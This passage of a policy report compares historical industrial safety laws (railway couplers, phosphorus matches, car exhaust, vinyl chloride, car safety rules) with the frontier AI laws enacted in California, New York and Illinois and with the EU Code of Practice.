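Ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay, since Usselman (1999), in *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation*, found that early American railways exchanged technical information quite freely because they did not think they were competing over technology. They had more trouble acting together. Schwantes, in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry*, writes that most of their early voluntary associations published reports and then faded away without carrying out real reforms. Compared with those associations, the coupler agreement was fairly successful.

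### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Railways generally opposed safety legislation during the 1880s, mainly because of the cost. Then several states passed conflicting rules, and the American Railway Association came to support a federal law that would replace them, according to *This Day in Labor History* (2022), a series on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done, although Congress still fought over the bill for a long time.

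*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, a U.S. federal law, took effect in stages. From 1 January 1898, railways engaged in interstate commerce could use only cars that coupled automatically on impact and that workers could uncouple without going between them. Each train also needed enough air-braked cars for the driver to control its speed without brakemen. The act let the American Railway Association propose a standard height for couplers, and the ICC, then the federal railway regulator, adopted the association's figure in June 1893.

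The fine was $100 for each violation, but the act also let workers and other railways put pressure on a holdout. Courts had often denied compensation to injured railwaymen on the ground that they had accepted the risks of the job. The act removed this defence if the equipment was illegal, even if the worker had known about it and stayed. A railway that had fitted its own trains could also refuse other lines' cars if they lacked suitable brakes, as the newspaper summary *Safety Appliances on Cars* reported. A holdout therefore risked losing the traffic it exchanged with the rest of the network.

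The ICC used its authority to extend the railways' deadline to 1 August 1900. Lawyers, Guns & Money treats the delay as a sign of the industry's overwhelming power. That is plausible, but the railways also had to refit most of a national fleet during a depression.

The first act left gaps, which Congress and the courts closed over the next 15 years. The act was hard to apply to railways that ran within a single state but exchanged cars with interstate lines, so in 1903 Congress extended the requirements to all vehicles on interstate railways. Congress also required air brakes on at least half the cars in each train, and the ICC raised this to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904, reproduced by FindLaw), a worker lost his hand while joining a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not lock together.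 The Supreme Court held that "any car" in the act included locomotives. In 1908 it ruled that a railway could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment.

### How much the act changed

McDonald gives the number of trainmen killed and injured in coupling accidents each year. The table converts some of these figures into rates.

| Year | Killed | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
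|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 1.7 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 1.1 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 147 | 0.9 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 188 | 1.0 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 163 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 198 | 0.7 | 11.1 |

Comparing deaths in 1893 and 1900 would overstate how many lives the act saved. Deaths fell by 129 in the first year alone, more than the total fall between 1893 and 1900, and railways cannot have refitted their cars that quickly. The depression that began in 1893 is a better explanation, because it reduced traffic and the number of inexperienced new workers.

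The injury figures are more convincing. The rate fell by 43 per cent between 1900 and 1901, the years on either side of the final deadline, although the number of trainmen was growing. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* shows that trainmen's death rate from coupling fell by 35 per cent between 1895 and 1901, while their death rate from all causes rose by 14 per cent. The new couplers almost certainly caused much of the fall in coupling deaths.

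It is harder to establish how many of those couplers the railways would have fitted anyway. Aldrich says the railways began installing the new equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. He credits a small group of regulators, workers and managers with starting the change, and says the ICC's first accident statistics then boosted it. On this account, Congress acted after the change had begun. Schwantes's work on the failure of the railways' voluntary associations gives more reason to think that a law was needed to complete it.

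If the railways had kept fitting couplers at the average pace of 1887 to 1893, a little over half the rolling stock would have had them by 1900. The new equipment was in fact widely diffused by then, according to Aldrich. But the projection probably underestimates what would have happened without the act, since each car fitted made it more worthwhile to fit the next. The act probably brought the change forward by several years and forced some lines to change that would have held out much longer. It added little for a railway like the Northern Pacific, which had already fitted most of its freight cars with air brakes.

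### Britain's weaker act of 1900

Britain had still not adopted automatic couplers in 1939, so Lawyers, Guns & Money is wrong about British couplers when it says that European countries required automatic couplers and air brakes years before the United States did. Britain's railways killed 582 of their employees and injured more than 15,000 in 1899, according to *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006), a study of how the railway companies dealt with the state. The companies asked for time to improve safety voluntarily and got Parliament to heavily revise the bill that became the Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900.

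The American act specified the equipment and set a deadline, while the British act only gave a government department, the Board of Trade, the power to make rules later. Everyone recognised in 1900 that goods wagons needed better brakes, but the companies disputed the details until 1911. The rules then gave the largest wagon owners up to 20 years to comply, and the companies were still getting extensions when the government suspended the rules in 1939.

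Automatic couplers did not even get that far. A committee of officials, companies and trade unions began to consider them in 1906, and reported the next year that fitting them to existing wagons seemed impracticable. Coal mine owners had large fleets of wagons and did not want to pay to convert them. The railways could not force them to, and automatic couplers were of little use unless nearly every wagon had them. The American act avoided this problem by banning railways from using unfitted cars, whoever owned them. Parliament could have done the same, but the railways did not want the expense either. Their costs were rising, and since 1894 the state had capped what they could charge.

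British workers also had less to gain from the change. In 1889, coupling killed 0.94 of every 1,000 trainmen in Britain and 1.73 in the United States. By 1901 the British rate was 0.74 and the American rate 0.78, so the new equipment had only brought the American rate down to about what Britain had without it. Britain's lower death rate in 1889 probably helped its companies resist, and it suggests that political will was not the only reason the two laws differed.

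### Phosphorus necrosis and the safer match

Matches made with white phosphorus could be struck on any rough surface, but the phosphorus fumes and particles poisoned the people who made them. BLS (1910), the economist John Andrews's investigation of the American industry for the federal Bureau of Labor, describes the disease. Phosphorus was thought to enter through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly rotted, sometimes draining through an opening in the neck. Surgeons often had to remove the whole jaw. According to the medical writer Fischer, as many as 40 per cent of patients died.

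The investigation covered 15 of the 16 match factories in the United States in 1909. In those 15 factories, 65 per cent of the 3,591 workers and 95 per cent of the women were exposed to phosphorus. Some manufacturers claimed that the disease had not been serious for 20 years, but Andrews quickly found records of more than 100 cases. Forty came from one of the most modern factories, where 15 people had lost one or both jaws.

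Better factory conditions reduced the disease without ending it. Britain tried strict rules and inspections for ten years, then gave up on them and banned white phosphorus in matches in 1908. Finland had done so in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. France followed in 1897 for financial reasons. The state owned the match monopoly and had to compensate sick workers, so it had its experts look for a substitute. They found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which is harmless and, like white phosphorus, makes matches that strike anywhere.

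An American company sold thousands of boxes of sesquisulphide matches a few years before the 1909 investigation. The matches worked well, which disproved a claim that they could not suit the American climate. But they cost slightly more to make (less than 5 per cent, by the company president's estimate), the public did not know why it should want them, and the company dropped them. BLS concluded that many manufacturers would gladly switch, but that competition was too fierce for any to do so alone.

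All the American makers were therefore holdouts, including the largest, the Diamond Match Company. A ban would require more than any of them was doing in normal production, though no more than French factories had done for over a decade. Matches are a poor example of codification because a law would put into practice what the firms had only agreed they should do.

### How a patent and a tax ended the poison match

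Diamond owned the American patent on sesquisulphide matches and offered to license it to other makers on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers also said they would accept a uniform law. But under a ban, the smaller makers would need a licence from their biggest competitor to stay in business.

*Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) follows the campaign for the law, which the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reforming academics, led from 1909. Diamond had denied that its workers were getting the disease, and one of the association's leaders recalled that the company began to cooperate only after the association documented cases. In 1910 Diamond offered the independent makers a licence to its patent. When a congressional committee asked their representative whether they had signed because it was good business, he answered,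 "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond revised the terms, then transferred the patent to trustees, and in January 1911 gave it up at President Taft's request.

That removed the smaller makers' best objection, but it left a constitutional one. Most people believed that Congress had no power to regulate manufacturing within a state. The states did have that power, but none wanted to go first and drive its factories to other states. The association therefore proposed a federal tax too high for anyone to pay. Russia had already shown that this could work. It had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905, and a year later only one Russian match in 50 contained white phosphorus.

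Congress passed the tax in April 1912. From July 1913, makers of white phosphorus matches would owe 2 cents on every hundred, according to Ward's later federal study, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (1926). Moss notes that a box of 500 to 1,000 matches usually cost about 5 cents, so the tax on it was 10 to 20 cents. Switching to the safe match would have added about a quarter of a cent at most. American production of white phosphorus matches stopped, and the government abstract of *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits both the tax and the availability of the substitute.

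The tax did not cover fireworks, and in 1925 three of the country's fireworks makers still used white phosphorus. Ward found 14 definite cases of the jaw disease among their workers, two of them fatal. One maker wrote that it wanted to stop using white phosphorus but felt compelled to continue until its competitors stopped too, and it asked for a federal ban.

### What made the holdouts reachable

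The two successful laws and the two failures differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| Case | Who had to change | How others could check | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American couplers | Many railways | By looking at the car | A ban on using unfitted cars |
| British couplers | Railways and coal mines | By looking at the wagon | None specific to couplers |
| Matches | 16 factories | Tax stamps and factory numbers | A prohibitive tax |
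| Fireworks | Three makers | No federal system | None at the federal level |

The small number of match factories helped. The industry had shrunk from 75 factories in 1870 to 16 in 1909, so the government had few places to watch and reformers had few owners to persuade. But Congress also managed to regulate the railways, which were far more numerous. And three fireworks makers could not reach an agreement among themselves. Having few firms makes a law easier to enforce, but does not seem to make it unnecessary.

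Compliance was easy to observe in both successful cases. Anyone at a junction could see which coupler a car had, and the railway receiving the car had a reason to look. For matches, Congress relied on the tax system. The tax law reproduced in *White Phosphorus Matches* required manufacturers to register, post bonds, keep books, display a factory number and put stamps on their packages. This was a large improvement on ordinary factory inspection. BLS found that one state's chief factory inspector had not known that two of the state's match factories existed. A safety procedure inside a company is much harder to check than a coupler or a stamp, so noncompliance by AI developers that hold out would be harder to detect.

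Sharing equipment helped adoption in the United States but hindered it in Britain. American railways that had fitted their cars needed the rest to follow, and the act let them turn away cars without suitable brakes. In Britain, the coal mines' wagons ran in the same trains, so the mines' refusal made the whole change seem impracticable. Participants who share equipment have an interest in what the others do, but the holdouts have the advantage unless the law covers all of them.

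Companies also could not avoid either law by crossing a border. A railway could not move its tracks to another country, and a federal law removed the advantage of moving a match factory to another state. Foreign matches were a more serious gap. The United States imported about $200,000 of matches in 1907, nearly two thirds of them from Sweden and Norway, and Sweden let its factories export poisonous matches that they could not sell at home. Congress therefore banned imports from the day the tax began, and exports a year later.

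## Laws that demanded more than any firm did: car exhausts, vinyl chloride and car safety

The coupler and match laws required things that some firm already used. In December 1970 Congress went further and ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90 per cent within five or six years, although nobody was selling a car that clean. Four years later OSHA cut the legal limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to one. Both rules largely worked, but the exhaust limits took effect years late. The American car safety agency also tried to force new technology in the 1970s, but it lost in court and eventually settled for requiring equipment that many new cars already had.

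### The 90 per cent cut in car exhaust

California had started with the opposite approach, requiring exhaust controls in the 1960s only after a minimum number of developers had shown that their devices could meet the state's target at a reasonable cost. This gave carmakers a reason not to develop working devices, since they would then have to install them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled by accepting a court order that barred them from sharing research on those controls. A legislature that waits for existing practice gives the firms it wants to regulate some control over when the law takes effect.

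California's fairly small programme became a model for the national one, according to Equitable Growth (2016), but the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required technology that did not exist yet. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade body for makers of emission controls, explains that lawmakers knew this, and that most of them thought carmakers would develop the technology only if the law forced them to.

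| Pollutant | Required cut | First models covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 90% | 1975 | Full cut from 1980 models |
| Carbon monoxide | 90% | 1975 | Full cut from 1981 models, with waivers for some |
| Nitrogen oxides | 90% | 1976 | Cut of about 75% from 1981 models |

Ford told Congress in 1970 that existing technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to an article on the environmental site Resilience. Congress passed the emissions cuts anyway. But it allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*.

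The carmakers asked for the extra year in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused, and they took the agency to court. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges found that the companies had shown the technology was unavailable and that the EPA had failed to rebut this. They sent the decision back to the agency rather than ordering the delay themselves, and Ruckelshaus granted it in April 1973.

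He also set interim limits that still required carmakers to make substantial cuts in 1975. Time magazine reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" by the interim limits and that Henry Ford II promised to look for legal and political ways to soften both the interim and the final standards.

### How the catalytic converter arrived

By then most of the industry was relying on the catalytic converter, a canister coated with metals such as platinum. As exhaust gas flows through it, the metals make carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The suppliers Engelhard and Corning worked with carmakers on the device. Lead in petrol ruins the coating, so the EPA made sure that drivers could buy unleaded fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, dates the American phase-out of leaded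 petrol to these rules. The converter therefore depended on a change in the fuel industry that no carmaker could have brought about alone.

Almost all carmakers fitted this type of converter to meet the 1975 limits, according to the California Air Resources Board, but it did little to reduce nitrogen oxides. The three-way converter, which handles all three pollutants, spread when stricter limits arrived between 1979 and 1981.

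Meanwhile, the EPA and Congress each granted further delays to the final standards. In 1977 Congress amended the Act again, setting new dates and a weaker limit for nitrogen oxides. New cars did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxide limit until the mid-1990s.

Ford's warning was therefore partly right, because the industry as a whole could not have met the full standards in 1975. But Ford had described the technology of 1970, which the law was meant to change. A 1972 EPA test also undermined the claim that the cuts were impossible, because a small Honda with a redesigned engine met the 1975 limits without a converter. Honda, a newcomer with a small share of the American market, had less to lose from a strict standard than the dominant companies did.

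Research on the converter predated the law. A Department of Transportation report traces the three-way system to work at carmakers and chemical companies in the 1950s. It attributes the system's adoption in the late 1970s partly to tighter limits and partly to other factors, including cheaper components and carmakers' wish to defend their American market shares. But the research had existed for about 20 years without reaching ordinary cars, and it is hard to see why it would have reached them without a law. A buyer who pays for a cleaner exhaust gets almost none of the benefit, because the cleaner air is shared with everyone else.

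Patents support this account. In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) examined patents on emission controls alongside the American standards enacted from 1970 to 1998 and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the exhaust standards with the government's attempt to force airbags and similar devices into cars. They argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. The exhaust case fits this argument well. Carmakers got several delays, but each was short, and they had to meet interim limits in the meantime.

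### Vinyl chloride, from 500 parts per million to one

On 22 January 1974 OSHA learned that workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had developed a rare liver cancer that their jobs might have caused. The plant turned vinyl chloride gas into PVC, a common plastic. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride*, experts had until then regarded the gas as only moderately toxic to the liver. The legal ceiling on exposure came from the standards that OSHA had adopted wholesale in 1971.

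| Stage | Limit on vinyl chloride in workplace air |
|---|---|
| Original standard | 500 parts per million at any time |
| Emergency standard, April 1974 | 50 parts per million |
| Proposal, May 1974 | "No detectable level" |
| Final standard, October 1974 | 1 part per million averaged over eight hours, and no more than 5 over any 15 minutes |

The limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride fell by a factor of 500 in nine months. That overstates how much the factories had to change, because many workers already breathed much less than the old limit allowed. Even so, producers said they could not meet the final limit. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes a warning that "a valuable industry may disappear" if the rule eliminated all exposure.

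The industry sued, but on 28 January 1975 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's vinyl chloride standard, which protected 6,500 workers in plants that made the gas or the plastic. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* notes that the judges emphasised the danger to workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. They held that OSHA could require improvements that firms had not yet developed.

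Plants then met the standard for roughly a quarter of the cost forecast during the rule-making, which was about $1 billion. Producers sealed leaks and found ways to clean their reactors without sending workers inside to scrape them. They also learned to remove more of the leftover gas from the finished plastic and could use some of what they recovered.

The forecast was too high largely because it gave too little weight to new methods. *Osha's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, a case study in a wider review by the Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's estimates with what happened. The review found that one of OSHA's main weaknesses was judging how far leading-edge technology and targeted innovation could reduce hazards. An agency that estimates a rule's cost using only existing equipment will tend to overestimate it, and the error grows the further the rule goes beyond existing practice.

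Other industry warnings may still be right. The Cry Wolf Project collects predictions that turned out to be wrong, so its examples cannot show how often such predictions are right. Vinyl chloride rules were also easier to comply with, because a few large chemical companies made the gas and had the engineers to redesign their plants.

### A safety agency that began by copying

Congress had also wanted to force carmakers to develop new safety technology. In 1966 it voted unanimously for the law behind what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 review of the agency's first fifty years, Mashaw and Harfst write that Congress expected it to compel innovations that carmakers would not pursue by themselves, and to treat cost as secondary.

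The agency's first standards were more modest. The Act required it to issue them by 31 January 1967 and to base them on "existing safety standards". It drew on the federal government's specifications for the cars it bought and on voluntary standards from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Government purchasing had already given carmakers a reason to offer the equipment, so the first rules extended to private buyers much of what government drivers already had.

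NHTSA later credited 18 technologies linked to its standards with saving lives in passenger cars. Mashaw and Harfst note that carmakers had introduced every one of them before the relevant standard. 14 of the 18 were already in at least half of new cars when the standards took effect. The standards therefore required little of the leading firms, but they still covered many cars that lacked the equipment. Carmakers tended to put safety features in luxury models first, so extending them to cheaper cars mainly helped people who could not afford those models.

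### Seat belts, truck brakes and the courts

The agency became more ambitious around 1970, when few Americans wore their seat belts. It wanted cars to protect occupants without any action on their part, using "passive restraints" such as airbags or self-fastening belts. It also wanted heavy trucks to stop within 216 feet from 60 miles per hour without locking their wheels. In practice, this would have required antilock brakes, which were common on commercial aircraft but not on road vehicles.

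Anyone affected could challenge a rule in court before complying with it, and between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of the ten cases decided. In 1972 an appeals court struck down most of the passive restraint rule because the crash test was not objective enough. The ruling left only one option in place, a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Ford had promoted this interlock, and the agency had opposed it. Carmakers put interlocks in their 1974 models, and furious drivers complained to Congress. Safety campaigners estimated that the device could save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring it. Congress also banned any belt warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

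The truck brake rule failed in a different way. NHTSA had already relaxed the required stopping distance when the manufacturer PACCAR and others sued in January 1975, and it relaxed it again during the case, to 293 feet in 1976. The court ruled in 1978 that the agency needed better evidence that trucks with antilock brakes were reliable and safe in use. Manufacturers then had little reason to install the brakes. One American supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984.

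The judges' concern was serious, because an unreliable brake on a heavy truck can kill people. But a technology-forcing rule could almost never meet their requirement, since a device that few firms use cannot have a long record of use. The evidence eventually came from Europe and Australia, where manufacturers had kept developing the brakes and had fitted them to 2.4 million vehicles by 1991. NHTSA required the brakes in 1995. In 2009 it adopted a stopping distance of 250 feet for most large trucks, close to the 245 feet it had proposed in 1971.

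Regulators also revived the passive restraint rule, with better results. The Reagan administration cancelled this later version, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the administration had not justified the cancellation, partly because it had ignored airbags. The government reissued the rule the next year. It offered to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed seat belt laws, so the carmakers lobbied for them. Belt use rose from about 14 per cent in 1983 to 88.5 per cent in 2015.

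Ford chose airbags to comply, and newspapers began reporting on drivers who had walked away from serious crashes. Other carmakers soon competed to offer more airbags. Mashaw and Harfst think the airbag industry might have disappeared without the agency's long campaign. They also think thousands of people died because of the delay, since manufacturers could have mass-produced airbags years earlier.

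### Recalls and rules for equipment already in cars

The courts were rejecting NHTSA's rules but upholding its orders to recall defective cars, so the agency put its effort into recalls. These covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980. But a later survey for Congress traced only 2.4 per cent of accidents to the condition of the vehicle, so a recall could work well for one model and still make little difference to total deaths. Mashaw and Harfst found no solid evidence that the benefits of recalls come close to their costs, though they cite one statistical study in which a recall reduced accidents in the affected model by about 10 per cent.

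Rule-making picked up again after 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it. NHTSA issued eight major safety rules between 2003 and 2013, and Mashaw and Harfst conclude that all eight largely codified what carmakers were doing, had promised to do or could easily do. The rule expected to bring the largest benefits was the 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Carmakers had put the system in 29 per cent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 per cent by 2011. The rule required it in almost all new cars and light trucks from the 2012 model year. About 98 per cent of existing systems met the rule's technical standard.

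The estimated benefit of this rule depends almost entirely on what one assumes carmakers would have done without it.

| What would have happened without the rule | Deaths the rule prevents each year |
|---|---|
| No vehicle has the system | 5,300 to 9,600 |
| Carmakers stop at 71 per cent | 1,547 to 2,534 |
| Carmakers continue at their earlier pace | Some at first, then none after about 2012 to 2015 |

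NHTSA used the second assumption. Mashaw and Harfst find the third more plausible, since Ford had already announced that it would fit the system to every vehicle, and a carmaker that left out a cheap device its competitors all used would have risked lawsuits. If they are right, the rule got the system into the remaining vehicles a few years sooner at most. That could still have saved a few thousand lives, which is a lot for a device costing an average of $58 a vehicle.

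The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes the claim that NHTSA retreated from making rules. He told Congress in 2013 that the agency had continued to issue many rules after its defeats and that the defeats had not led to more recalls. His own figures do show a drop, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules is a poor test. They are probably right, because a rule that requires what carmakers already do counts the same as one that forces them to invent something.

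NHTSA's estimates are also a reason to be cautious about how much any of its rules achieved. It estimates that vehicle occupant deaths per 100 million miles fell from 4.61 in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002, but would have fallen to 2.18 without any of the safety technologies it studied. Better roads and changes in who drives, and how, could account for much of that smaller fall.

The agency's later approach still depended on its earlier one. It could wait for carmakers to introduce safety features only because buyers had come to want them, and the fight over airbags had helped create that demand.

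### The emergency braking pledge and the stricter rule

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, negotiated a voluntary pledge with 20 carmakers to fit the system to nearly all their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the carmakers had met the last target. NHTSA's 2024 federal rule requires much more of the brakes than the pledge did.

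| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles | At least 95% | All new light vehicles |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | September 2029 for large carmakers |

Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as far to stop from 62 miles per hour as from 25. Its sensors therefore have to recognise an obstacle from much further away, where they are more likely to mistake a harmless object for a dangerous one. If the car then brakes hard for no reason, it can cause a crash.

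The pledge achieved what it set out to do and put the technology on the road years before any federal rule. But the target was so easy to meet that keeping the pledge was little evidence of how well the brakes worked. Many current systems perform far better than the pledge required. IIHS attributes this partly to its own ratings, which added a pedestrian test in 2019 and a higher-speed vehicle-to-vehicle test in 2024. Carmakers want good ratings because buyers read them, so private testing raised standards here without a legal requirement.

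The carmakers objected to the rule. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected some details but denied their other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, arguing that it was not feasible with current technology (Claims Journal, 2025). The Alliance's chief executive had called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible" (Breana Noble, *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*). In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance said that carmakers had developed the technology and pointed to their voluntary commitment.

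On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, and the public has 60 days to comment, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests the decision is final. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

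Those tests support what the carmakers say about present technology, but they cannot show what carmakers could achieve by 2029 if they expected the deadline to hold. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. When Ruckelshaus granted his delay in 1973, he also set interim limits. NHTSA's announcement mentions no interim requirements, so a carmaker could use the extra two years without having to show any progress.

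### Conditions under which law ran ahead of practice

A handful of cases can show that some likely causes are not necessary, or not sufficient, for a law to demand more than any firm already does. They are too few to isolate the actual causes, especially since several of the likely ones often occur together.

Disasters help governments act quickly, but they seem to affect when a government acts more than how much it demands. The cancers in Louisville led OSHA to move from a weak limit on vinyl chloride to a very strict one in nine months. No single disaster preceded the exhaust standards, which responded to smog that had been getting worse for decades. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the first new safety management rule mainly made an existing industry document binding.

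Political competition was important in 1970. President Nixon expected that Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the clean air bill, might run against him in 1972. Campaigners linked to Ralph Nader had accused Muskie of being soft on polluters, so both men had reason to propose stricter standards. Nixon did not invite Muskie to the signing ceremony, an episode Daniels et al. call the "Muskie brouhaha". OSHA could set the vinyl chloride limit without such a contest because Congress had already given it the power to do so. Competition for votes can also weaken a rule, as it did when Congress banned the interlock. Drivers noticed the interlock every time they started the car but barely noticed a catalytic converter.

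Agency expertise mattered more for enforcing the requirement than for setting it. Congress chose the 90 per cent cut the month the EPA opened, before the agency could have known what carmakers could do. The court order against sharing research had also left little common knowledge about emission controls. According to Vinsel, the EPA assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant delays. That gave it a better basis for telling real obstacles from excuses. OSHA badly misjudged the cost of its vinyl chloride limit, but the limit still worked. NHTSA, whose research capacity is tiny compared with the industry's, has mostly let carmakers choose which technologies to develop.

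Suppliers may partly substitute for the government's own expertise. Companies such as Engelhard stood to profit from a strict exhaust standard, so the government could learn what was possible from them as well as from carmakers. Truck brakes also had suppliers, but the court's ruling destroyed the suppliers' American market before they could prove their product.

Every rule that succeeded had a measurable target, such as grams of pollution per mile or parts of gas per million parts of air. Companies could choose how to meet the target, and an inspector could check whether they had. The court rejected the first passive restraint rule because it did not consider the rule's test objective. But a measurable target is not enough, since a rule that set stopping distances in feet also failed. Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed unit of measurement, which makes it harder to write a bill that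 goes beyond current lab practice.

Judicial review best explains why the results differed so much in the same decade.

| Rule | Who set the requirement | What the court did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust cuts, 1970 | Congress | Questioned the refusal to delay, but left the standards in place | Mostly met, five or six years late |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | OSHA | Upheld the limit | Met, for less than forecast |
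| Passive restraints, early 1970s | NHTSA | Rejected the crash test | Delayed until the late 1980s |
| Truck brakes, 1975 | NHTSA | Demanded evidence from real use | Antilock brakes required 20 years later |

The judges who upheld the vinyl chloride limit gave most weight to the danger, while the judges in the car safety cases gave most weight to whether the rule was practicable. The laws also differed, since the 1966 Act required safety standards to be "practicable" and "objective". The exhaust standards survived sceptical judges because Congress had put the requirement in the statute. As another court wrote in a 1974 case about tyre labels, "No administrative procedure test applies to an act of Congress." The judges in the exhaust case could question how the EPA had handled a request for delay, but they could not decide that the 90 per cent cut was unreasonable.

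When a statute is specific, a court can strike down a rule for being too weak. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to require a warning when a tyre was significantly underinflated. The agency let carmakers use a cheaper system that worked only about half the time, and consumer groups sued. In 2003 the court struck down that option because the Act required a system that could detect any underinflated tyre. NHTSA had to adopt the stricter version, and the carmakers did not challenge it.

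## The enacted AI laws compared with what labs were already doing

The first American frontier AI laws, in California and New York, largely require the biggest developers to produce documents that several of them were already publishing. Similarly, NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, now mostly requires equipment that many new cars already have. But the AI laws also impose duties that the companies' joint pledges never included, and legislators in both states considered much stricter versions. Illinois has since added a yearly outside audit, and the EU expects independent experts to evaluate the most powerful models.

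### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments overhauling it on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day but does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

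The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. It leaves the details to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document companies can sign to show how they meet those duties. The Code's safety and security chapter is the closest European equivalent of the state laws.

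Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, and CSIS compares state bills with the Code.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, possibly as a summary |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Public, partly machine-readable | To the EU's AI Office |
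| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly through a separate EU directive |
| Security of model weights | Describe it | Describe it | Describe it | Keep models secure |
| Outside evaluation of models | Disclose any use of it | Disclose any use of it | Disclose any use of it | Required, with exceptions |
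| Audit of compliance | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a normal deadline of 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.

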